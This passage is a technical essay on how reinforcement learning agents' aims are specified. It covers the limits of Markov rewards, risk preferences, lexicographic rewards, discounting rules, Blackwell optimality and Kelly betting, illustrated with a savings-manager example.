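The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to 10, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The two totals would be equal whatever the rewards were, because each pair of policies uses all four rewards once. They would also stay equal under discounting, which shrinks an account's rewards equally under every policy. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

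The fifth axiom fails again, because the client prefers bonds in the second account after choosing shares for the first, but prefers shares after choosing bonds. Under the axiom, a first step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse their order. If the state also records what the other account holds, the client can give a reward of 1 whenever the two accounts' holdings differ.

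Sometimes a looser standard is enough, under which every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not score the same. If this client objected only to having shares in both accounts, a reward of 1 for bonds and 0 for shares would give the three acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the bad one 0. No Markov reward could give all three the same highest total without giving it to the bad one too.

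Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. They give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of how actions change the environment, which nobody has for a stock market. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

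Finding a suitable reward is easier when the aim is one particular policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. For instance, the agent could earn 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for any other. But writing this reward requires already knowing the right policy. Skalse and Abate add that in complex problems an agent rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the inferior ones correctly.

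### Aversion to risk

The axiom that a cautious client violates depends on how she expresses her caution. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, yet many people would take the 5. A utility that rises more and more slowly with the total reward, such as its square root, can represent this preference. The certain 5 then scores about 2.24, while the gamble averages about 1.66.

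This client maximises expected utility, so she satisfies the first four axioms. She violates the fifth, as an example with a year worth 16 placed before futures worth 0, 9 and 20 shows. The added year reduces the difference in utility between the futures worth 0 and 9 from 3 to 1, or to a third of its former size. It reduces the difference between 0 and 20 from about 4.47 to 2, or to 45 per cent, so no single γ fits both. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a fixed discount factor, a Markov reward can't express any utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows.

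There is an exception if the discount factor may vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Suppose the yearly gains are never negative and the utility of a total G is 1 − e^(−aG), where a larger a means more caution. When the first step brings a gain of x,

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−ax)) + e^(−ax)u(h).

This has the form the theorem requires, with a discount factor of e^(−ax), so a client with this kind of caution needs no added memory.

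Other clients subtract a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, from the average total. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is four times the variance, always adding 1 gives totals of 1 or 2 and scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Adding 1 only after a 0 always gives a total of 1 and scores 1. The best action therefore depends on the earlier result. Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the earlier result to the state.

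Such a penalty also breaks Independence, and memory can't fix that. The client prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. If each is mixed with an even chance of 0, the first becomes a toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, and the second remains a certain 0, which scores 0. She now prefers the second, even though it can never give her more than 0. This is a reason to doubt that the penalty describes what she wants.

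### Limits on risk

A client might instead ask for the highest average gain with no more than a 20 per cent chance of a loss. Bonds gain 3 per cent for certain. Shares gain 6 per cent on average but lose money 40 per cent of the time, so she ranks bonds above shares. Suppose a fair coin now decides between each fund and a cash account that earns nothing. The mix of bonds and cash gains 1.5 per cent on average with no chance of a loss. The mix of shares and cash gains 3 per cent on average with a 20 per cent chance of a loss, which her limit allows. She now prefers the mix with shares, so her ranking has reversed and Independence fails.

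Continuity also fails. A coin toss between shares and bonds averages 4.5 per cent, just meets the limit and ranks above bonds alone. With any higher chance of shares, the gamble exceeds the limit and ranks below bonds, so it goes from better than bonds to worse without ever being equally good.

That coin toss is also the client's best policy if the two funds are her only options. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) makes the same point about an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Its best policy may be to forage with probability one half, whereas maximising an expected sum of rewards never requires randomness. Many savers would be unhappy to learn that their manager had tossed a coin over their money, so a limit on the chance of loss, calculated before the toss, may not be quite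 what they meant.

### Optimising the whole distribution

A broader repair is to let the client state her aim in terms of the distribution of totals a policy might produce, meaning each possible total and its probability. She could ask for the highest average over the worst tenth of cases, or for a total close to a target. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows how to plan for many such aims. Dynamic programming finds good actions by working backwards from later steps to earlier ones. For each state, the paper's version keeps the whole distribution of future totals instead of the average that the standard version keeps.

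The distribution alone doesn't extend the range of aims. Without extra memory, the method can solve only problems that the standard version also solves. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore add a "stock" c to the state, which starts at a chosen value and changes with each reward r by the rule

new c = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. For the client who wants $11,000 after two years, the stock can start at −$1,000 because she still needs $1,000. With no discounting, a year in bonds moves it to −$700, and a successful year in shares moves it to $1,000. The manager can then buy shares when the stock is negative and bonds when it is positive, without remembering how the stock reached its current value.

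Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent on these principles and tested it on small grid worlds and the video game Pong. By changing its starting stock, they could get a single trained agent to reach various specific scores in Pong. However, the agent has to estimate a whole distribution for every combination of state and stock, and the method works only for aims that meet certain mathematical conditions. Learning this way is still far easier than learning a separate response to every history, which they describe as potentially intractable.

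### Several aims and strict priorities

A client often has several aims, such as growth, easy withdrawals and avoiding certain industries. She could give each aim its own reward, but Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce her ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate totals would give the same ranking. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people.

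Some natural aims can't be written as a weighted sum. Suppose three plans give two siblings 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. A manager who wants the worse-off sibling to do as well as possible picks the third. No weights make that plan the best, because if the weights add up to 1, it scores 4 and one of the other plans always scores at least 5. Apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward also can't express a strict order of priority, the number of targets the agent meets, or the pursuit of one aim once another has reached a threshold.

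Strict priorities violate Continuity. A client might hold that no gain justifies any risk of losing her home. She prefers a 6 per cent gain to a 3 per cent gain, and either to losing the home. Continuity then requires some gamble between the 6 per cent gain and losing the home to be exactly as good as the 3 per cent gain. No such gamble exists, because she prefers the 3 per cent gain if there is any chance of losing the home and the gamble if there is none.

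The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences without Continuity can still have utilities if each utility is a list of numbers. The client compares two lists lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second numbers only if the first are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends the result to decisions over time. With a single kind of disaster, two numbers are enough. A disaster gets (−1, 0) and a safe outcome gets 0 followed by its ordinary utility, so the first number of a gamble is minus the chance of disaster.

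If the future has utility (u₁, u₂), putting an ordinary step with reward r and discount factor γ in front of it gives

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the chance that the rest of the run stays safe. Without discounting, a year worth 4 followed by a 10 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise a gain of 6 scores (−0.1, 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 6) = (−0.1, 9). If the same year is followed by a 9 per cent chance of disaster and no gain, the score is (−0.09, 3.64). The client prefers the second option because its chance of disaster is lower.

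With these lexicographic rewards, and discounting at every step, some policy is still best from every starting state, depends only on the current state and never randomises. Such a policy may not exist under limits on risk. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the Independence axiom, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and limits on risk violate.

The drawback is that the client can never trade a little safety for a large gain. Almost any two savings plans differ slightly in their chance of disaster, so the second number might rarely affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that aims ruling out all trade-offs may be uncommon in practice and that lexicographic problems remain hard to solve. They also note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

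### Goods that the client can't compare

Completeness fails when someone has no ranking between two options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to ask whether people can always compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If a client is indifferent between leaving her savings to her daughter and leaving them to a hospice, an extra $100 for the hospice should make her choose the hospice. If she finds the two incomparable, she may still be unable to choose after the $100 is added.

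Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution also violates Completeness, because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. This is a less convincing case against the axiom than the hospice example, where the manager needs an answer. Evolution has no client choosing between grass and grasshoppers, so the missing ranking isn't obviously a gap in anyone's preferences.

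Bowling and colleagues mention that the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the axioms without Completeness in 1962. With that version, nobody has to invent an exchange rate between the daughter and the hospice. But an agent with incomplete preferences will face choices that its instructions don't settle, and it then has to ask the client or choose arbitrarily.

### What a reward means

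A reward of 7 means nothing until we know how rewards combine and how policies are ranked as a result. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare this to language. A goal is written in rewards, as a sentence is written in words, and the goal's meaning is a preference between policies. Doubling every reward changes how the goal is written but not which policies are preferred.

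Other changes look harmless but do alter the meaning. Abel and Ho discuss a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself for each improvement on the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best policy is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. A savings manager who earned a bonus whenever the account rose above $10,000 could collect it repeatedly by letting the account fall and recover. If each fall below $10,000 cost him as much as the bonus, the cycle would earn him nothing.

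On this view, ways of writing goals differ in which preferences they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming but can't express some preferences. Temporal logic, which describes goals with terms such as "always" and "eventually", can express some of these.

The 2021 theorem establishes only that some finite environments contain a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho overstate the result when they summarise it as true of every finite environment. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a client can make either action best, or both equally good, by choosing a reward for each.

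They also speculate that any account of goals connected with experience can ultimately be expressed as some kind of preference. If so, a client can check a proposed reward without understanding its numbers, by looking at how it ranks pairs of policies and saying whether she agrees. If she disagrees, the numbers may be badly chosen, in which case she can change them. Or she may have an aim, like "exactly one account in shares", that no choice of numbers can express until the agent remembers more.

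## Choosing how to add up results over time

Even if a reward for each step can capture the client's aims, her manager may have to choose between a plan that gives a small reward soon and one that gives a larger reward later. To rank them, he needs a rule for combining rewards from different times. Adding up the rewards works if the plans end, but if they run forever, both totals may be infinite, and then he can't use them to rank the plans.

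Let rₜ be the reward t steps from now, starting with r₀, and let E stand for expected value. Most work in the field uses one of three rules.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Finite-horizon total | E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁], for a horizon of h steps |
| Discounted total | E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1 |
| Long-run average | the limit of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁]/h as h grows |

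### Three actions with different delays

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives an example in which each rule for adding up rewards picks a different action. An agent chooses once among three actions, each of which gives no reward at first and then a fixed reward at every step for ever. The quick action gives 2 per step after a delay of 2 steps, the middle action gives 10 per step after 5, and the slow action gives 11 per step after 6.

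| | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Long-run average | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Total over 1,000 steps | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 |

With a discount factor of γ, an action that yields no reward for d steps and then x on every later step has a discounted total of xγᵈ/(1 − γ). The quick and middle actions tie when 2γ² = 10γ⁵, which makes γ the cube root of 1/5, or about 0.585. The middle and slow actions tie when 10γ⁵ = 11γ⁶, which makes γ 10/11, or about 0.909. Raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.92 therefore changes the chosen action from the middle one to the slow one.

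The finite-horizon total is just as sensitive. The quick action wins over five steps, but over six the middle action beats it by 10 to 8. The middle action stays ahead up to 15 steps, ties with the slow one at 16 and loses to it from 17 onwards. Kaelbling and colleagues say the middle action is best over 1,000 steps. This appears to be a slip, because with these payoffs the slow action earns 984 more.

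### Adding up to a fixed date

A finite horizon suits a client who knows when she will need the money. The best policy then usually depends on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

Under this rule, nothing after the end date counts. If a client judges the manager who looks after her buildings by ten years of rent, the manager has no reason to repair a roof in the tenth year. The client can correct this problem by adding the buildings' value at the end to the last year's reward, but she then needs someone to value them.

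Often nobody knows when the work will end. The agent can then look a fixed number of steps ahead each time it acts, which engineers call receding-horizon control. But an investment manager who always looks five years ahead will never make an investment that takes six years to pay off, even if he keeps the account for forty years.

### Reasons for discounting

A discounted total needs no end date, and people give several reasons for discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that is part of the problem from discounting added to make the problem easier to solve.

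One reason of the first kind is that the run might end at any time. If the client's account has a 3 per cent chance of closing each year, it is still open after t years with probability 0.97ᵗ. Her expected total without discounting then equals a discounted total with γ = 0.97. This works only if the chance stays the same and the manager can't affect it. But a client's risk of dying rises with age, and a reckless manager can cause the account to close. In such cases, including the ending among the possible states is more accurate.

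Interest is another reason to discount later gains. If the client can earn 3 per cent in bonds, $10,300 next year is worth $10,000 now, so γ = 1/1.03, or about 0.971. This argument applies to money she can take out and reinvest, but not to a year of good health, which she can't invest. It also fails if she leaves all gains in the account and judges the manager by the balance on a fixed date. The yearly gains then add up to the growth in the balance, and a dollar gained in the last year counts as much as a dollar gained in the first.

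The client may also be impatient. If the money and the waiting are both hers, the manager can treat her impatience as a preference. Impatience is a weaker reason to discount when other people do the waiting. Jonsson (2020) notes in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* that concerns about fairness and sustainability have traditionally ruled out discounting when the rewards stand for the welfare of future generations. Real impatience may not follow a constant discount factor, and other patterns, such as hyperbolic discounting, can make a person reverse her own plans.

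The remaining reason is convenience. If no reward exceeds R, a discounted total can't exceed R/(1 − γ), so it can't be infinite. Discounting also makes values easier to compute. A standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the reward for the best action plus γ times the expected guess for the next state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so reducing the error to a tenth takes at most 22 passes at γ = 0.9, 230 at 0.99 and 2,302 at 0.999. Without discounting, the guesses may never settle.

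Engineers can reasonably discount future results for convenience, but that convenience has no bearing on what the client wants. In Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments, a high discount factor made an agent learn slowly, and a low one led it to worse policies. It can still make sense to train an agent with a shorter horizon than the one its client judges it by, as long as nobody uses the training score as the final measure of its performance.

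### How far ahead a discount factor looks

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which people often call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps, because a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted total of 100, the same as 100 steps without discounting.

The figure is only a rough guide to how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight falls after the hundredth step, and it takes 459 steps to cover 99 per cent. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 per cent as much as the same reward received now, so the agent effectively ignores it.

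The effect of a discount factor also depends on how long each step is. For a manager who acts once a year, a factor of 0.99 implies an effective horizon of a century. If he acts every day with the same factor, a dollar a year from now counts for less than 3 cents. A programmer who makes an agent act more often without adjusting the discount factor therefore makes it more short-sighted, perhaps without noticing.

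### Preferences that imply discounting

Another argument for discounting starts from principles. In work published in 1960 and 1972, the economist Tjalling Koopmans set out conditions, outlined below, on how a person ranks infinite streams of outcomes.

- **Continuity:** she can rank all streams consistently, and small changes at every date make only a small difference to how good a stream is.
- **Sensitivity:** what happens in the first period makes a difference to at least some streams.
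- **Independence:** her ranking of outcomes in the first period, or in the first two together, doesn't depend on what comes later, and her ranking of what comes later doesn't depend on the first period.
- **Stationarity:** if two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their ranking unchanged.
- **Best and worst:** there is a best possible stream and a worst one.

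Koopmans showed that someone who meets these conditions ranks streams by a discounted sum u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …, where xₜ is the outcome at time t, u is its utility and γ lies between 0 and 1. Independence makes the total a sum with one term for each period. Stationarity makes each period's weight the same constant γ times the one before. Continuity requires γ to be below 1, because otherwise tiny changes at infinitely many dates could add up to a huge one. Together the conditions imply impatience, although none of them assumes it directly.

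The argument depends on its conditions, and an ordinary saver's preferences can violate them. Suppose a client with a tuition bill due in five years prefers $10,000 in year five to $10,500 in year six, because only the $10,000 arrives in time. If both payments come a year later, both miss the bill and she prefers the larger one. Adding an identical year in front of each stream has reversed her ranking, which violates stationarity. The client from the previous section who cares only about her best year violates Independence.

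Stationarity alone doesn't lead to discounting. Jonsson points out that some rules that never discount satisfy it too.

### Counting every date equally

The long-run average is the best-known rule that doesn't discount. It suits work that goes on indefinitely and where the agent can always recover from a bad start, such as running a warehouse. It is no use for tasks that end, because if all rewards are zero after the last step, every policy has a long-run average of zero.

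The long-run average is also unaffected by any finite stretch of bad behaviour. Suppose one plan earns 5 a year from the start, while another loses 1,000 a year for 50 years and then earns 5 a year. After h years, the second plan's average is 5 − 50,250/h, which is about −45 after a thousand years and 4.95 after a million. In the limit it is 5, so the two plans score the same, although no client would call them equal.

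The overtaking criterion puts this right by comparing running totals. If uₜ and vₜ are the expected rewards at step t under two policies, the policy that earns u is at least as good if

lim inf (as T → ∞) of [(u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T)] ≥ 0.

The bracket is u's total lead by step T, and the lim inf is the lowest level to which that lead keeps returning. The steady plan stays 50,250 ahead of the losing one for ever, so it ranks higher.

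But there may be no overtaking-optimal policy, meaning one that is at least as good as every other by this test. In a savings version of Jonsson's example, fund A pays 2 in every odd year and nothing in even years. Fund B pays 1.5 in the first year and then 2 in every even year. Fund A's total is 0.5 ahead after each odd year and 1.5 behind after each even year, so neither fund is at least as good as the other by this test.

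One repair is to average the lead itself. Fund A's lead averages (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5, so fund B ranks higher by this criterion, called "average overtaking". Jonsson gives a reason for stopping there. He considers rankings that respect every improvement, treat all dates equally, satisfy stationarity and meet two technical conditions. If such a ranking has a best policy among those that always do the same thing in the same state, that policy is also the best of them by average overtaking.

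In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no rule can give every infinite stream of yearly outcomes a numerical score and have both of two attractive properties. The score should rise when one year improves and none gets worse, and it should stay the same when two years swap outcomes. No rule can do both even if each year can only be good or bad.

To see why, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each year. For any number x between 0 and 1, build a stream whose good years are those with fractions below x. Then turn its earliest bad year into a good one. The improved stream must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores for x. For any larger number y, the original stream has infinitely many more good years than the original stream for x. It must therefore score higher than the improved stream for x, if necessary after swapping two of its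 years, which doesn't change its score. So the gaps for different numbers never overlap, and each contains a different fraction. That would require at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1, but there are fewer.

Even if we only rank the streams instead of scoring them, according to Jonsson, nobody can explicitly define a ranking that has both properties and compares every pair of streams of this kind. Each rule therefore falls short in some way. Discounting treats dates unequally, the long-run average ignores some improvements, and overtaking leaves some pairs unranked.

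A client with a ten-year plan can ignore this problem, because a plain total over ten years has both properties. The problem arises for a university endowment or a public pension fund, which has no final year.

### Discounting as little as possible

The mathematician David Blackwell proposed a compromise in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted total for every discount factor γ above some threshold less than 1. In the three-action example, the slow action is Blackwell-optimal because it is best for every γ above 10/11. For the two funds that pay in alternate years, fund A's discounted lead is 2/(1 + γ) − 1.5, which is negative whenever γ exceeds 1/3. Buying fund B is therefore Blackwell-optimal, although it never overtakes fund A.

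Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. If a policy acts only on the current state, its discounted total is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. Two such totals are therefore either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many of these policies, their order stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

Blackwell optimality counts a bad start, unlike the average. But a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible long-run average, so a permanent gain, however small, outweighs any finite loss. If the plan that loses 1,000 a year for 50 years then earned 5.01 a year forever, it would rank above the steady 5, though the client would need about five million years to catch up. The criterion also slightly favours early rewards. It ranks 2 followed by 1 above 1 followed by 2, though both add up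 to 3.

A convenient way to find a Blackwell-optimal policy would be to solve the ordinary discounted problem with one high discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal.

This condition is stricter than requiring one action to stay optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between three actions with discounted totals of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The action worth 1 is optimal for every discount factor γ from 1/2 upwards. But at exactly 3/4 the last action is also worth 1, so a program that solves the problem at that discount factor might return it, although it is worse at every higher one. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, not 1/2. Grand-Clément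 and Petrik say that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, overlooked the difference.

Trying a few discount factors until the best policy stops changing isn't safe either, because a policy that beats another at 0.9 and 0.95 may lose to it at 0.99. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, the discount factors below 1 divide into finitely many ranges, each with its own optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that even with only two policies, the better one can switch any number of times as the discount factor rises.

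Researchers have therefore looked for a discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the strongest general guarantee so far. It covers problems with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. If ρ is the interest rate that corresponds to the discount factor, so that γ = 1/(1 + ρ), any positive ρ is low enough if

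1/ρ > 4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C,

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 things, rounding the half down. With ten states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in tenths, C is 462. The next table applies this guarantee and two earlier ones to a problem of that size. The 2025 guarantee comes from Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*.

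| Source of the guarantee | Effective horizon that is certain to be enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 10⁵⁷² steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues | about 10³⁰ steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | about 2 × 10¹³ steps |

This is a huge improvement, but 2 × 10¹³ steps is still far longer than any client cares about. Some of that length is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem that amounts to buying lottery tickets. With the same numbers, each ticket costs 19 and has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps playing will eventually win, so buying is Blackwell-optimal, but it is worthwhile only for an agent with an effective horizon of roughly 19 billion steps. The guarantee in the last row of the table is therefore within about a factor of a thousand of the best possible.

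Discount factors this close to 1 also make computation harder. Several standard methods take time roughly proportional to the effective horizon, and Gaubert and colleagues say that their bounds don't yield a fast algorithm. Linear programming works better in theory, according to Grand-Clément and Petrik. Dewanto and Gallagher also warn that if γ is too close to 1, rounding errors may erase the small differences between early rewards, and the computer may return a policy that is best only on average.

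All these guarantees assume that someone knows the exact rewards and probabilities. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, ask what an agent can learn from experience. Suppose two funds seem to have the same long-run return, and one has a lower entry fee. If the returns are exactly equal, the cheaper fund is Blackwell-optimal. If the other fund earns even slightly more each year, it is better. The manager can't prove from any amount of data that the two returns are exactly equal, so he can never be sure that he should choose the cheaper fund.

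Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm whose chance of recommending a wrong policy still shrinks towards zero. It treats returns as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance, and it tightens that tolerance as data accumulate. They also prove that an agent can know when to stop learning only if a single policy satisfies the equations for both the best average and the best start. With the two funds, the manager's advice may well be right from some year onwards, but he can't tell the client which year that is.

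The idea is easier to apply when every run is short. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to make language models reason more briefly, putting success first and the number of steps second. For any finite set of problems, the highest Blackwell discount factor is below 1. Any discount factor between that value and 1 gives policies that would also be best without discounting, so shorter reasoning is preferred only among policies that succeed equally often.

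If the discount factor γ is too low, the model learns to give up accuracy to save steps. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 80 per cent of the time after 100 steps and another is right 78 per cent of the time after 50, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. At γ = 0.999, the shorter reasoning scores 0.742 and the longer 0.724, so the model learns the shorter one. The longer reasoning scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9995.

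## Choosing between the average over many runs and the course of one run

Each rule in the last section ranks policies by an expected value, but the client will live through only one run. When gains and losses compound, almost every run may be far from the average.

### A bet whose average grows while most players lose

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) discusses a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Suppose the client stakes her whole $10,000 and leaves everything in for 100 rounds.

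Each round multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, which averages 1.05, so the mean grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If she gets as many heads as tails, her wealth therefore shrinks by a factor of √0.9 a round, a loss of about 5.1 per cent. After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting sum, which is $1.3 million. The median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the starting sum, which is $52. She has about a 14 per cent chance of getting the 56 or more heads she needs to come out ahead.

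Rare runs account for the difference. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads. Only about one run in 62,000 has that many, and each such run turns $10,000 into at least $11.7 billion. If a thousand clients played separately, their average would usually be well below $1.3 million, because probably none of them would have such a run.

The clients could get close to the mean by pooling their money. If a hundred of them tossed separate coins and divided the total equally after every round, the pool would typically grow by about 4.9 per cent a round. Peters argues that the expected value of wealth describes this kind of pooling, which one person can't do alone. A savings manager can't get the same benefit for clients who all hold the same share fund, because they all lose money in the same years.

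### The stake that grows fastest

The client can also improve her typical result by staking less. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each round, a head multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a tail by 1 − 0.4f. Over many rounds the shares of heads and tails both approach one half, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per round by

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

Typical growth is highest when 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = ¼. A head then multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and a tail by 0.9, so one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, which is growth of about 0.6 per cent a round. If she stakes half her wealth, typical growth is zero, and if she stakes more, her wealth shrinks in a typical run.

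The method comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do, but with some errors. If the bets pay even money and the wire is right with probability q, the gambler's capital grows fastest when he stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of it on each bet. If the wire is right 60 per cent of the time, he should stake 20 per cent. Staking everything would maximise his expected capital, but after many bets he would probably be broke.

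Kelly used the logarithm of wealth because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. His reason did not depend on how much the gambler values money. Kelly wrote that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but never reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected gain.

In a game that never ends, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

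### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing that long sequences don't remove the need to ask what the client values. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) describes offering some lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and the colleague would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer, which has a chance of less than 1 in 2,000.

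Samuelson proved that this can be a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. The hundredth bet would then lower his expected utility, whatever happened in the first 99, so he would do better to take only 99. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. For example, if his distress doubles with every $100 he loses and halves with every $100 he gains, one bet multiplies his expected distress by (2 + ¼)/2 = 1.125. A hundred bets multiply it by about 130,000, although he would almost certainly end up richer.

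The proof assumes that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth, which may not have been true. Suppose that each dollar below his starting wealth matters to him 3.5 times as much as a dollar above it. A single bet then has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 350 = −75. Two bets have an expected utility of −25, but three have +56. He would refuse one bet, as he did, and also two, but gladly take a hundred, while maximising expected utility throughout. Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem to such cases. Whelan (2024) reports in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that Ross (1999) and others later gave examples of people who can consistently accept many gambles that they would refuse singly.

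Samuelson suggested that his colleague really wanted to split the risk rather than multiply it. A hundred bets of $2 against $1 bring $50 on average and can't cost him more than $100. An insurance company's owners do something similar when they sell half their shares to new owners. The company still insures the same number of ships, but more people share each loss.

### Nearly certain to win, but not best for everyone

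In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Samuelson granted that someone who follows Kelly's rule is virtually certain to end a long sequence with more money, but denied that this makes it the best rule for every client. The table shows why, using the 50/40 bet. Each client may stake any amount up to her whole wealth in each of 100 rounds, and w is her final wealth.

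| Fraction staked | Utility for which it is best | Mean multiple | Median multiple | Chance of losing over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1/8 | −1/w | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 1/4 | ln w | 3.5 | 1.9 | 14% |
| 1/2 | √w | 11.8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| All | w | 131 | 0.005 | 82% |

Each client would choose the same fraction whether there was one round or a million, so even over a longer horizon the others wouldn't choose the Kelly fraction of one quarter. Even early supporters of the growth rule accepted that it doesn't suit everyone. Latane (1959) admitted that for some utility functions no amount of repetition justifies it.

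Samuelson had already attacked the idea of choosing whatever will more probably leave you better off. Suppose fund X has a 51 per cent chance of gaining $1 and otherwise loses $10, cash does nothing, and fund Z has a 51 per cent chance of losing $1 and otherwise gains $10. X probably beats cash, and cash probably beats Z. But Z beats X unless X gains and Z loses, so if the two are independent, Z does better about 74 per cent of the time. A manager who always picked the likelier winner would switch from Z to cash, from cash to X, and from X back to Z. Kelly's rule avoids this problem because it ranks plans by a single number, but being likely to win is not enough to justify it.

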